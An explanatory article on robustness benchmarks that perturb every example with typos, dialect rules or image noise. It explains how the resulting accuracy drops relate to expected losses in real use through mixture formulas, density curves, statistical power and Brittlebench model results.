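# Robustness tests that perturb every example, and what their accuracy drops say about real use

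## What does it mean to apply a perturbation with probability 1.0?

A robustness test measures how far an AI system's accuracy falls when its inputs change in ways that should not matter. Most such tests start with an ordinary test set, which might include the question "Which planet in our solar system has the most moons?" A short program replaces one letter in each of two words with a letter from a neighbouring key, producing "Which plamet in our solar systen has the most moons?" The right answer is still Saturn. The program is a *transformation*, a rule that changes an input but should leave the correct answer alone. The change itself is a *perturbation*, whether it comes from a program, a hurried typist or an unfocused camera.

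Researchers have built tests of this kind for typing errors, spacing, paraphrase and dialect grammar, and for blur and noise in photographs, where ImageNet-C was an early example. Adversarial tests instead look for the smallest change that misleads a model, as *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) explains. A typo or blur rule involves no such search. Designers apply it to every example in the test set, often by setting its probability to 1.0. Real users make typos in only some of their messages.

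### The paired design

The model answers every item twice, once as written and once transformed. Let $c_i$ equal 1 if the model gets original item $i$ right and 0 if it does not, and let $c_i'$ record the same for the transformed item. Over $n$ items the *accuracy drop* is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - c_i') = \frac{b - r}{n},$$

where $b$ counts the items that the transformation breaks (right before, wrong after) and $r$ counts the items that it repairs. If a model answers 850 of 1,000 original questions correctly and 800 of the transformed ones, $D$ is 5 percentage points. Some papers would express the same result as a relative fall of 5.9 per cent, so it pays to check the unit before comparing two studies.

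Each item is its own control, so a harder set of questions can't explain the drop. Pairing also reduces the noise. Suppose the 5-point drop comes from 90 items that went from right to wrong and 40 that went from wrong to right. The standard error of $D$ is then about 1.1 points, compared with 1.7 if the tester had used one sample of 1,000 questions for the original wording and a separate sample of 1,000 for the transformed wording.

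$D$ can be small even when many answers change. One rule in *perturber*, a software library of text transformations (Tran, 2026), swaps easily confused words such as "their" and "there". Its net effect on accuracy was close to zero on every model, yet about fifty answers changed on each. Some scoring methods therefore don't count repairs. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper behind the HELM benchmark suite, counts an item as robustly correct only if the model gets every version right, including the original. With 90 broken and 40 repaired items, accuracy falls by 9 points under that method, while $D$ is 5.

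The design also depends on the correct answer staying the same. If a transformation makes a question unanswerable, $D$ counts the program's mistake as the model's. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that perturbs items from existing tests, used a language model to check 2,400 items altered by the four riskiest word-level transformations. The check found five items that had lost information needed for the answer, for instance because the program had broken up a phrase like "greater than". That is about 0.2% of the items, too few to affect $D$ meaningfully.

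### Four settings behind one number

"Probability 1.0" sounds like a full description of a test, but it fixes only one of at least four settings.

The *application probability*, $p$, is the chance that a transformation is attempted. Most commonly, $p$ applies to whole examples, so $p = 1.0$ means that the program runs on every one. Often this is just the software's default. AugLy, the library behind several of the Brittlebench transformations, lets callers set a probability for each transform, and its reference documentation lists a default of 1.0. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, deliberately applied every character-level method to all test samples and separately capped the number of changes in each.

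That cap belongs to the next setting, which controls how much of one example changes. An *eligible site* is a place in an input that a transformation can change. If a typo rule skips words of fewer than four letters, the question about moons has six eligible sites among its ten words: "Which", "planet", "solar", "system", "most" and "moons". *Density* is the share of those sites that the program changes. The version with "plamet" and "systen" has a density of one third. At full density the question becomes "Whoch plamet in our solsr systen has the mosr moins?" A benchmark that perturbs every example could produce either version.

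Designers decide what counts as eligible. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) restricts typos to tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, that contain at least one letter. In programming problems, it changes only the written description so that the code stays intact. Designers also choose the probability of changing each eligible item. Romanou and colleagues give each word a 0.5 probability of a typo by default, with at least one word changed, so their program targets every question but only about half the words in each. *Multi-VALUE* (2022) applies its dialect rules with a probability of 100, 60 or 30 per cent, depending on how widespread each grammatical feature is.

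*Severity* is how strong each change is. If "planet" is misspelled as "plamet", with one wrong letter, most readers will not slow down, but if it becomes "pkamwt", with three, many would need the rest of the sentence to recognize the word. For an image, severity might be the radius of a blur. The Brittlebench typo setting includes a per-character probability of 0.5, which, taken at face value, would change about three letters in a six-letter word.

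A benchmark may also apply several transformations together. The standard HELM recipe puts the text in lower case, contracts phrases such as "it is", tries to misspell each word with probability 0.1, and replaces each space with one to three spaces. Brittlebench applies its perturbations separately. When transformations are combined, their order can matter. In Tran's example, capitalising each word and then merging neighbouring words turns "hello world" into "HelloWorld", but the reverse order produces a different string.

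Papers use different terms for these settings, so the same number can mean different things. *LANTERN* (2026) perturbs 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the words in a question and calls these levels intensities. In *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026), an intensity is a count, 4 or 16. For word perturbations, the count is limited by the length of the prompt, so an intensity of 16 would alter all ten words of the question about moons. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses "severity" for the fraction of words perturbed, which is a density, and its typos change one letter in each chosen word. In *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), the "perturbation strength" $p$ is a probability per character.

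If each of the last two is set to 0.30, the fraction of words changes three letters in the question about moons, while the probability per character changes about thirteen of its 42 letters and leaves a six-letter word intact only 12 per cent of the time. "Density" also has another meaning in linguistics. *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020) measures it as dialect features per token of text. A speaker who uses a feature at every opportunity can still have a low density in that sense if the opportunities are rare.

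### Attempted and realised change

Even when the program runs on every example and at every eligible site, some examples can come out unchanged. For instance, the question about moons contains no phrase that a contraction rule could shorten. The *realised change* is the difference between the text before and after the program runs, regardless of the settings.

A perturbation applied to every input can still leave some inputs unchanged. An input may contain no eligible site, or the program may skip a site because of the random draw or because it has no replacement. Stanford CRFM's *Perturbations*, the documentation for the HELM code, says the probability for word swaps applies "given that a substitution is available". Misspellings come from a list of common errors that does not include every word. If all ten words in the question about moons were on the list, a probability of 0.1 per word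 would still leave the spelling untouched in $0.9^{10}$, or 35 per cent, of runs. The share is higher if some of the words are not on the list.

Few benchmarks report how many examples a perturbation actually changed, though this is easy to measure. *NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 117 transformations written by volunteers, lists a "transformation rate" next to each change in score, which is the percentage of sentences that the transformation altered. For transformations meant to test robustness, the average rate ranged from 59 per cent on a set of paired questions to 88 per cent on full-length film reviews. One other transformation altered 1 per cent of short film-review sentences and 21 per cent of the full-length reviews, since a longer text has more places where a rule can apply. Accuracy did not change on either set. Without the rates, a reader might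 take that as proof of robustness, even though almost none of the short sentences had been altered.

Dialect tests also leave some entries unchanged. *Task-Agnostic Low-Rank Adapters for Unseen English Dialects* (2023) reports that the Multi-VALUE rules changed, on average, more than 88 per cent of test entries for every dialect except Chicano English, which is close to colloquial American English.

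A high transformation rate doesn't measure how much of each item changed. Tran measures that with edit distance, the number of character edits that separate two strings, scaled by length. Two hypothetical tests could differ greatly in edit distance even if both had 1,000 questions of ten words each and used $p = 1.0$ per example and per eligible site.

| | Typo benchmark | Contraction benchmark |
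|---|---|---|
| Rule | Misspell each word of four or more letters | Turn "it is" into "it's", and so on |
| Questions with an eligible site | 1,000 | 150 |
| Eligible sites in the whole set | 6,000 | 150 |
| Questions changed | 100% | 15% |
| Words changed | 60% | 3% |
| Accuracy drop, all questions | 3 points | 3 points |
| Accuracy drop, changed questions only | 3 points | 20 points |

Overall accuracy drops by the same amount in both benchmarks. But if the model always gives the same answer to the same text, all 30 net losses in the contraction benchmark come from the 150 altered questions, and contractions do far more damage per altered question than typos do. A reader who saw only "$p = 1.0$, $D = 3$" would think the two were equally harmful.

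Setting $p = 1.0$ gives the most perturbation that one program can make to one set of texts, which can be less than real inputs contain. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, built rules that insert regional Korean dialect markers into standard sentences. Even at a probability of 1.0, the text did not reach the level of real dialect, because the inventory had too few markers. The source text also limited the perturbation. In prose with a written style, places where the rules could apply occurred at only 22 to 62 per cent of the rate in real dialect data.

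### What a drop could say about use

A deployed system receives both perturbed and unperturbed inputs. The share that are perturbed is the *incidence*, written $\pi$, which depends on the users, whereas the test's designer chooses $p$. Real perturbations also have their own densities and severities. The *expected drop in use* is the average loss in accuracy over all the inputs the system receives. If incidence were the only difference between test and use, this drop would equal $\pi D$. The problem is to work out what can be inferred about it from $D$ when users perturb only some of their inputs, and in their own way.

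Romanou and colleagues, for example, report a word-level accuracy drop of 6.49 points for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. To calculate this *worst-of-group drop*, they took the largest drop from any word-level perturbation on each of six multiple-choice benchmarks and averaged the six. Typos alone lowered the same model's accuracy on MMLU, one of the six, by only about 2 per cent. There are three ways to read the 6.49-point figure.

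The drop of about 6.5 points from the model's published scores would predict its performance in real use only if nearly every input arrived perturbed, about as heavily as in the test and in the most harmful of the ways tested. The usual motivation for these benchmarks encourages people to read the drop as a forecast. Romanou and colleagues, for example, argue that clean tests can overestimate performance because they leave out the noise in what users type.

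The 6.5-point drop could also be an upper bound on users' loss, but only if real perturbations are no more damaging than the program's, and a high value of $p$ cannot establish that. The argument for the bound is that users make fewer and milder errors than the program. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* makes a version of this argument for its fairness tests, which swap dialect words, names and gendered terms "deterministically whenever possible". The paper says this "should overestimate any performance disparities", and it prefers overestimating them to underestimating them. In the same passage, it concedes that its word swaps are not a strong simulation of African American English. This weakens the bound, because a test that leaves out part of what speakers do may also leave out part of the harm.

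On the most cautious reading, the drop measures a weakness and has no direct link to real use. A *stress test* deliberately applies a perturbation more often or more strongly than ordinary use does. *VALUE* (2022), a dialect benchmark, describes its purpose this way. It modifies its test data as far as the rules allow and warns that the density of dialect features "may appear exaggerated". On this reading, the 6.49 points show a buyer that the model copes badly with at least one kind of damage to words. To learn how much that matters in practice, the buyer would have to look at the messages that customers send.

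## How does a drop at probability 1.0 translate into an expected drop in use?

Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of a test set correctly, but only 80 per cent after a program has put typos into every question. The accuracy drop $D$ is 10 points. If one in five of the questions that real users send contains typos like the program's, a natural estimate of the accuracy drop in real use is a fifth of 10, or 2 points. That estimate is right only if typos are equally common in the questions they damage most and in the rest. In many cases where it is badly wrong, the drop in real use is still no more than 10 points.

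### The mixture formula

Let $d_i = c_i - c_i'$ be the loss on item $i$ when the program perturbs it, which is 1 for a broken answer, −1 for a repaired one and 0 otherwise. Many programs make random changes, so a question might get a harmless typo on one run and a damaging one on the next. For these programs, $d_i$ is an average over runs, equal to the model's score on the original minus its chance of answering a randomly perturbed version correctly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call that chance "probabilistic robustness" in *PRBench*. If a classifier gets an image right, and still does under 95 of 100 random perturbations, $d_i$ is 0.05. An adversary who could choose the perturbation would use one of the other five and succeed every time.

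A test with $p = 1.0$ per example perturbs everything, so it measures the plain average, $D = E[d]$. In use, let $Z_i$ be 1 if input $i$ arrives perturbed and 0 if it does not. An unperturbed input loses nothing, so the loss on each input is $Z_i d_i$, and the expected drop in use is

$$D_{\text{use}} = E[Z d] = E[Z]\,E[d] + \mathrm{Cov}(Z, d) = \pi D + \mathrm{Cov}(Z, d).$$

The middle step is the definition of covariance. $\mathrm{Cov}(Z, d)$ is positive when users tend to perturb the inputs where it does the most harm, negative when they tend to perturb those where it does the least, and zero when the two are unrelated. If it is zero, the simple estimate is correct. For example, if 200 out of 1,000 questions contain typos, the model loses a net 20 answers on those 200 and none on the other 800, so accuracy in use is 2 points lower, at 88 per cent.

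Epidemiologists do the same arithmetic when they estimate how much disease a harmful exposure causes. The toll of smoking depends on how many people smoke and what smoking does to them. What it would do to everyone else doesn't matter. In Gonçalves and Suzuki (2026), *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions*, the excess risk in a population is the share of people exposed multiplied by the effect among those people. *Optimal Covariate Adjustment beyond the Average Treatment Effect* (2026) uses the same identity for treatments. For a perturbation it reads

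$$D_{\text{use}} = \pi\,E[d \mid Z = 1].$$

The benchmark's $D$ is an average over all examples, whether or not they would be perturbed in real use. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) calls this kind of average the average treatment effect and distinguishes it from the average effect on the treated. The formula needs the second, which here is the average drop over the examples that are perturbed in use. The two are equal if those examples are a random sample of all examples.

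Benchmarks usually apply perturbations at random or to every example, so their results contain no information about the covariance between whether a perturbation occurs and how much it lowers accuracy. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), which feeds simulated sensor faults to forecasting models, explicitly states that it draws the faults independently of the data. This is good experimental design, but in a real power grid a heatwave might both break sensors and make demand harder to predict, and independent draws can't reveal that relationship.

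### Why the upper bound needs less than the estimate

Subtracting the drop in use from the benchmark's drop gives

$$D - D_{\text{use}} = E[d] - E[Z d] = E[(1 - Z)\,d] = (1 - \pi)\,E[d \mid Z = 0].$$

The gap between $D$ and the drop in use is the accuracy lost by perturbing inputs that users would have left unchanged. So for the same inputs and the same perturbation, $D$ is an upper bound on the drop in use whenever perturbing those additional inputs would not raise accuracy on average. This is true whether or not hard questions get more typos than easy ones.

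For example, suppose that perturbation lowers accuracy by 40 points on a fragile 20 per cent of inputs and by 2.5 points on the rest. The benchmark's overall drop is the weighted average, $0.2 \times 40 + 0.8 \times 2.5 = 10$ points. In all three rows of the table below, users perturb 20 per cent of their inputs.

| Inputs that users perturb | Average loss on those inputs | Covariance | Drop in use |
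|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of all inputs | 10 points | 0 | 2 points |
| All the fragile inputs and no others | 40 points | +6 points | 8 points |
| Sturdy inputs only | 2.5 points | −1.5 points | 0.5 points |

With the same $D$ and the same incidence, the drop in use can be 0.5 points or 8. Multiplying 20 per cent by 10 gives 2 points, which is four times too high in the first case and four times too low in the second. All three figures are below 10. The figure in the middle row is 2 points below it because the program also damages the sturdy inputs, which users never perturb.

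The bound can fail only if the perturbation would improve accuracy on the inputs that users leave unperturbed. Suppose the fragile fifth of inputs lose 60 points and the rest gain 2.5. The benchmark again shows a drop of 10 points, because the gains offset part of the loss, but if users perturb only the fragile inputs, accuracy drops by 12. Some models in *LANTERN* scored slightly higher with typos in the questions than without. Many such gains are probably due to chance, but a tester still can't assume that $d_i \geq 0$.

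A tester who has kept the item-level results can avoid the problem by using the share of broken items, $b/n$, as an upper bound on the drop, whichever inputs users perturb. In the earlier example, where $D$ was 5 points, 90 of the 1,000 questions break, so accuracy would fall by 9 points if users perturbed exactly those 90. This bound is pessimistic, particularly for models that choose their words partly at random, since some of their answers would change even if the question did not.

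The drop in use also can't exceed the perturbation's incidence, because each perturbed input can lose the model at most one correct answer. Finding this limit doesn't require a benchmark. If 3 per cent of messages contain a certain dialect construction, that construction can't lower overall accuracy by more than 3 points, even if $D$ is 10 and speakers' own version is harder for the model than the program's. For rare perturbations, a deployer may learn more from counting messages than from running the test. But the 3-point limit applies to the average over all messages, and accuracy could fall much further for the people who send that 3 per cent.

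### Are fragile inputs the ones that users perturb?

The losses vary from item to item. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, gave nine models questions from six datasets under 24 configurations, including paraphrases, stray characters and different sampling temperatures. They counted how often a model gave the same answer under all 24. On film-review sentiment, where every model was at least 95 per cent accurate, between 81 and 94 per cent of answers never changed. Across all the datasets and models, accuracy explained 92.4 per cent of the variation in consistency. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) finds a weaker pattern among individual problems, with a moderate correlation between answers changing under perturbation and difficulty, measured by how many models get the problem wrong.

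But an inconsistent answer doesn't lower accuracy if the model already got the original question wrong. The largest losses should therefore come from questions near the limit of what the model can do, and questions far beyond that limit should contribute little.

It is much less clear whether users perturb those borderline questions more than other questions. A patient who asks a hard question about an unfamiliar drug may well misspell its name, which would make the covariance positive. Someone who quickly types a question about the capital of France may make more typos, but the model would answer correctly anyway, which would make the covariance negative. A product could have both kinds of user.

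One remedy is to divide the inputs into groups within which incidence and loss are roughly unrelated, such as short factual questions and long medical ones. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of inputs, then

$$D_{\text{use}} = \sum_g w_g\,\pi_g\,D_g.$$

For the fragile and sturdy inputs in the middle row of the table, this gives $0.2 \times 1 \times 40 + 0.8 \times 0 \times 2.5$, or 8 points. Gonçalves and Suzuki recommend similar reporting in public health when an exposure affects some people more than others, because a single figure for the population can hide a group whose figure is very different.

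### Several perturbations at once

Most benchmarks apply more than one kind of perturbation and publish an average. If each input in use carries at most one kind, and which kind it carries is unrelated to the loss, the expected drop is $\sum_k \pi_k D_k$, where $\pi_k$ is the share of inputs carrying perturbation $k$ and $D_k$ is the drop when every input carries it. The published average uses weights the benchmark's designer picked instead of those shares.

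Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define robustness to image corruption as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by their approximate frequency in the real world. ImageNet-C, the benchmark they built to approximate this, has no such weights. It applies 15 corruptions at five severities each to the same validation images, so frost counts as much as defocus blur. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for robot-control models, also weights its perturbations equally. It describes the overall score as a summary of "a specified test mixture" and notes that a robot with frequent communication delays might need a different profile from one working in poor visibility.

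An average that weights every perturbation equally may not be an upper bound on the drop in use. Suppose blur lowers a classifier's accuracy by 20 points and noise lowers it by 5, for a benchmark average of 12.5. A camera that blurs 80 per cent of its pictures and never adds noise would lose 16 points, even though no picture is worse than those in the test. The largest single drop, here 20 points, is a safe bound because the shares $\pi_k$ add up to at most 1, so the weighted sum of the drops can't exceed the largest drop. This is a good reason to publish a worst-of-group drop, such as the 6.49 points for Claude Opus 4.5, alongside the average.

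Even the largest drop from a single perturbation may underestimate the drop in use if perturbations occur together. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, in the style of beginning learners of English. This lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, by 20.6 points. Typos at the highest rate lowered it by 19.1 points, and both perturbations together lowered it by 26.9. The combined drop is well below the 39.7-point sum of the separate drops but larger than either one, so neither single test gives an upper bound for users who write second-language English and make typos.

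### From errors per word to perturbed messages

To use the mixture formula, a deployer needs to know what share of inputs carry a perturbation. Error rates often come per word. If each word has an independent chance $q$ of containing a typo, the chance that all $n$ words escape is $(1 - q)^n$, so the incidence is

$$\pi = 1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

When $q$ is 2 per cent, at least one typo appears in 18 per cent of ten-word questions, 64 per cent of 50-word questions and almost 100 per cent of 500-word questions.

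The share of inputs containing a typo therefore depends on whether an input is one message or a whole conversation. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, collected 1,000 real conversations in which people worked through a task with a chatbot. Users wrote an average of 150 words over seven turns, or about 21 words per message. At the same 2 per cent rate, about 35 per cent of messages of that length would contain a typo, as would 95 per cent of 150-word conversations. The collection leaves out anyone who asked one question and left, so a typical exchange is probably shorter.

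An error rate per character needs to be converted to a rate per word before it goes into the formula. In *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019) asked 37,370 volunteers to copy sentences on their phones as quickly and accurately as they could. On average, the volunteers left 2.34 per cent of characters wrong. If those errors were independent, about 11 per cent of five-letter words would contain one, so using 2.34 per cent as the rate per word would understate the error rate for those words by a factor of nearly five.

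However, the errors are not independent, because some people make far more than others. The standard deviation between people was 2.08 percentage points, almost as large as the average, with a long tail of very inaccurate typists. When errors cluster like this, fewer messages contain a typo at the same average rate. Suppose half of all users never make a typo and the other half misspell 4 per cent of their words. The average is still 2 per cent, but only 43 per cent of 50-word messages contain a typo, compared with 64 per cent if everyone misspelled 2 per cent of their words. Even at 500 words, the share is only 50 per cent, because half of users never make a typo. The formula therefore tends to overstate how many messages are affected, and it does not show that the same people send most of them.

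The usual objection to $p = 1.0$, that not every real input is perturbed, is weaker for long inputs. If nearly every 500-word email has a typo somewhere, a test that puts typos in every email is realistic about the share of emails affected. But if 2% of words are misspelled, an average email has ten misspelled words, while a test with $p = 1.0$ *per word* would misspell all 500. Multiplying the accuracy drop by the share of emails with typos can't correct for that difference, because that share is already close to 1.

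### Density as a dose

The missing piece is how the loss grows as more of an input changes. Let $D(s)$ be the accuracy drop when the program changes a share $s$ of the eligible sites in every example, with $D(0) = 0$. A test at full density measures $D(1)$. If real inputs have densities $S$ that are unrelated to how fragile the inputs are, then

$$D_{\text{use}} = E[D(S)].$$

This is the average height of the curve over the densities that users produce, with untouched inputs counted at zero. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* describes the equivalent calculation for smoking, which combines the risk at each level of consumption with the number of people who smoke that much. If users either leave an input alone or perturb it as heavily as the test does, the formula reduces to $\pi D$. The same calculation works for severity, with a measure such as blur radius in place of density.

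A tester who has measured only $D(1)$ can estimate the drop at a lower density by assuming a straight line, so that a tenth of the density causes a tenth of the drop. This estimate may be too high or too low, depending on the curve's shape. In this invented example, all three curves reach a drop of 20 points at full density.

| Density | Straight line, $20s$ | Convex, $20s^2$ | Concave, $20\sqrt{s}$ |
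|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 points | 0.2 points | 6.3 points |
| 30% | 6.0 points | 1.8 points | 11.0 points |
| 50% | 10.0 points | 5.0 points | 14.1 points |
| 100% | 20.0 points | 20.0 points | 20.0 points |

A *convex* curve starts flat and gets steeper, so proportional scaling overstates the loss. One would expect this shape when the model can use the rest of the text to make up for a few damaged words and fails only when too little is left intact. A *concave* curve is steep at first and then levels off, perhaps because the first few typos make the model fail the fragile questions, leaving few for later typos to affect. Multiple-choice tests make this shape more likely, since accuracy has little room to fall once a model is guessing. Proportional scaling understates the loss on a concave curve, by a factor of three at 10 per cent density.

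If each word in the 21-word messages has a 2 per cent chance of a typo, 35 per cent of the messages are perturbed, and multiplying that share by $D(1)$ gives an expected drop of 7 points. This overstates the drop because it treats every perturbed message as if all 21 words were misspelled, when most contain a single typo. Averaging over the actual densities gives 0.4 points for the straight line, 0.03 for the convex curve and 1.6 for the concave one. Multiplying the share of perturbed messages by a drop is safe only if that drop was measured at a realistic density.

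Real models produce both shapes. When Liu and colleagues raised the typo rate on MMLU from 0.1 to 0.7, the accuracy drop grew from 10.5 points to 19.1 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.6 to 6.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. Scaling down in proportion from the higher rate would predict a drop at 0.1 of 2.7 points for Llama, about a quarter of the true figure, and 0.9 for Qwen, which is somewhat too high. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, fitted exponential decay curves to the output quality of text models as noise increased, which makes the loss concave. When a tenth of characters were randomly substituted, models that turn sentences into numerical vectors lost 37 to 49 per cent of their score on a sentence-similarity task. If the loss continued at that rate, it would pass 100 per cent before 30 per cent of characters had changed. This finding is a reason to measure the accuracy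 curve at low noise rates, but it can't replace that measurement because similarity scores are not accuracy on questions.

The upper bound holds for all of these shapes. It requires only that $D(s)$ never exceeds $D(1)$ at any density users produce, which is true of any curve that never falls. But a curve could fall. For example, a product might run a spelling corrector only on badly garbled messages, so lighter damage would reach the model uncorrected. In *LANTERN*, accuracy on MMLU declined steadily as typos spread from 10 to 50 per cent of words, but accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, showed no clear trend. Many tests also stop well short of full density. If a test misspells half the words, its result covers users who misspell up to half of theirs.

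### Conditions for the upper-bound reading

An accuracy drop at $p = 1.0$ is an upper bound on the expected drop in use if perturbing the inputs that users leave alone would not help on average, and if the following also hold:

1. The test items resemble the inputs that the system receives. Sensitivity varies a good deal by task. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), a 10 per cent typo rate left the Qwen models' scores nearly unchanged on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but lowered them from over 50 to about 45 on Belebele, a reading test.
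2. Real perturbations are the same as the program's or milder, in the sense that they do no more damage to the model. Fewer changes per input are not enough if each one is worse. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) argues that the perturbations expected in each application need careful modelling, which a general-purpose typo rule can't supply.
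3. The test includes every kind of perturbation whose harm the bound is supposed to cover. A typo test sets no limit on what dialect grammar costs. If the test covers several kinds, the bound is the largest drop among them and not their average.
4. Perturbations do no extra harm in combination. Where they occur together, the tester should either test them together or add up the separate drops. Adding is safe only if the combined harm is no greater than the sum, and on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, Liu and colleagues found it was greater for two of four models.
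5. The correct answer stays the same, both in the test and in use. A program that destroys needed information usually makes $D$ too large, so the bound still holds but says little. In *Unsure but Certain* (2026), a language model called LLaDA solved 76.5 per cent of maths problems containing real human typos, with the numerals left intact, and 37 per cent when a program swapped characters. A user who types £500 instead of £50 causes the opposite problem, a real loss that the test never counts.
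6. The bound allows for sampling error. The measured $D$ is itself an estimate, and about half the time it will be below the true value. For the 5-point drop on 1,000 questions, with a standard error of about 1.1 points, a one-sided 95 per cent upper limit is just under 7 points.

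## Why test with every example perturbed?

Most benchmarks perturb every question, mainly because the effect of a perturbation is easier to distinguish from chance when it can change more answers. A tester who wants to know how much accuracy would drop in real use could instead perturb a realistic share of the test set, such as one question in ten, and measure the loss directly.

### Statistical power

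Suppose a transformation changes a model's answer from right to wrong on 12 per cent of the items it is applied to, and from wrong to right on 2 per cent. On 1,000 items, the model loses 120 correct answers and gains 20, for a net loss of 100. If the transformation did no net harm, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, and the net loss would vary around zero with a standard error of $\sqrt{140}$, or about 12. A loss of 100 is more than eight times that. If the tester perturbs only a random 100 of the 1,000 items, the model loses about 12 correct answers and gains about 2. The net loss of 10 is less than three times the standard error, which is now $\sqrt{14}$, or about 3.7. At that rate of perturbation, the tester would need 10,000 items to get back to the original ratio.

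With a milder perturbation, the choice can determine whether the test detects an effect. The last two rows of the table are for a perturbation that makes correct answers wrong on 6 per cent of items and wrong answers correct on 4 per cent.

| Items perturbed, out of 1,000 | Broken | Repaired | Net loss | Standard error | Chance of so many breaks by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 120 | 20 | 100 | 11.8 | Less than one in a trillion |
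| 100 | 12 | 2 | 10 | 3.7 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 10.0 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3.2 | 38% |

The last column comes from the *exact McNemar test*, which uses only the items whose score changed. If the transformation does no net harm, each change is as likely to be a repair as a break, like the toss of a fair coin. The test calculates how likely it would then be to get at least as many breaks as were observed. Twelve or more breaks in 14 changes would be rare, but six or more in ten would be common.

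In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use this test to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. They recommend removing items whose scores are unlikely to change, because those items take compute but add no signal. They ran a model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with slightly random outputs, and dropped the questions that it always got right or always got wrong. This removed almost half the questions but kept 86 and 89 per cent of the changed answers in two later comparisons. Items that the program leaves unperturbed are an extreme case of items unlikely to change.

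Unperturbed items can even add noise if the tester reruns them. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged Llama model, or moved it to different hardware or software, 1.3 to 2.8 per cent of its scores changed, even with random sampling turned off. At 2 per cent, the 900 unperturbed items in the example would add 18 accidental changes, raising the standard error from 3.7 to 5.7. A net loss of 10 would then no longer be clear evidence of harm. The tester can avoid this by reusing the original answers for those items.

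Perturbing every item also makes the results reusable. They show how the model responds to the perturbed version of each item, so a deployer can use the mixture formula to estimate accuracy at any incidence of perturbation. A test that perturbs only 100 of 1,000 items fixes the incidence at 10% and doesn't show how the model would respond to perturbed versions of the other 900.

These arguments support perturbing every example, but not every word. Perturbing more examples doesn't change the effect on each one, so the tester can scale the accuracy drop down afterwards. Misspelling more words in each example would change the effect itself, usually making it larger. To scale that down, the tester would have to know how accuracy varies with the share of words misspelled.

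### People whose every message is perturbed

For some people, an incidence of 1.0 is realistic. A beginner in English writes every message with a beginner's grammar and vocabulary. A person with a hand tremor may mistype something in each message, and someone who writes in a dialect may use it in all of them.

Suppose 2 per cent of a product's users are in this position, they send as many messages as everyone else, and the perturbation lowers the model's accuracy for them from 90 to 80 per cent. Average accuracy over all messages falls by only 0.2 points, which most monitoring would miss, but wrong answers for these users double from one in ten to one in five. A test that perturbs every example measures the 10-point drop they experience.

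But very few people make an error everywhere they could. In the phone-typing study by Palin and colleagues, a volunteer two standard deviations worse than average would have left about 6.5 per cent of characters wrong. If those errors were independent, about 29 per cent of this person's five-letter words would contain a typo, and so would nearly every 21-word message. A test that misspells every word would therefore represent almost nobody, but one that puts typos in every message and in fewer than a third of the words would represent this typist.

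### Comparing models with Brittlebench

Testing every example also lets researchers compare models on the same damaged questions. Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues built mainly at Meta, is a large recent example. The October 2026 version covers eight models, all from 2025 or earlier: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, three sizes of Qwen 3 and three Llama models. The main results come from six multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, GPQA and LogiQA. The perturbations fall into four groups:

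- Word-level changes add typos or runs of extra spaces, delete common words such as "of", merge or split words, or put spaces around punctuation.
- Padding puts quotation marks, spaces or blank lines before and after the prompt.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to reword the question in one of three ways.

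The default settings alter the text heavily. Each word has a 0.5 chance of a typo, or a 0.3 chance of being merged or split. After each character, the extra-space rule has a 0.1 chance of inserting up to ten spaces. Padding adds five characters at each end.

The table gives results for prompts without worked examples. Drops are in percentage points, and "worst" means the largest drop in a group. The word-level averages are calculated from the six separate drops that Romanou and colleagues publish.

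| Model | Original accuracy | Worst word-level | Average word-level | Worst padding | Worst augmentation | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 2.7 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
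| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 3.7 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
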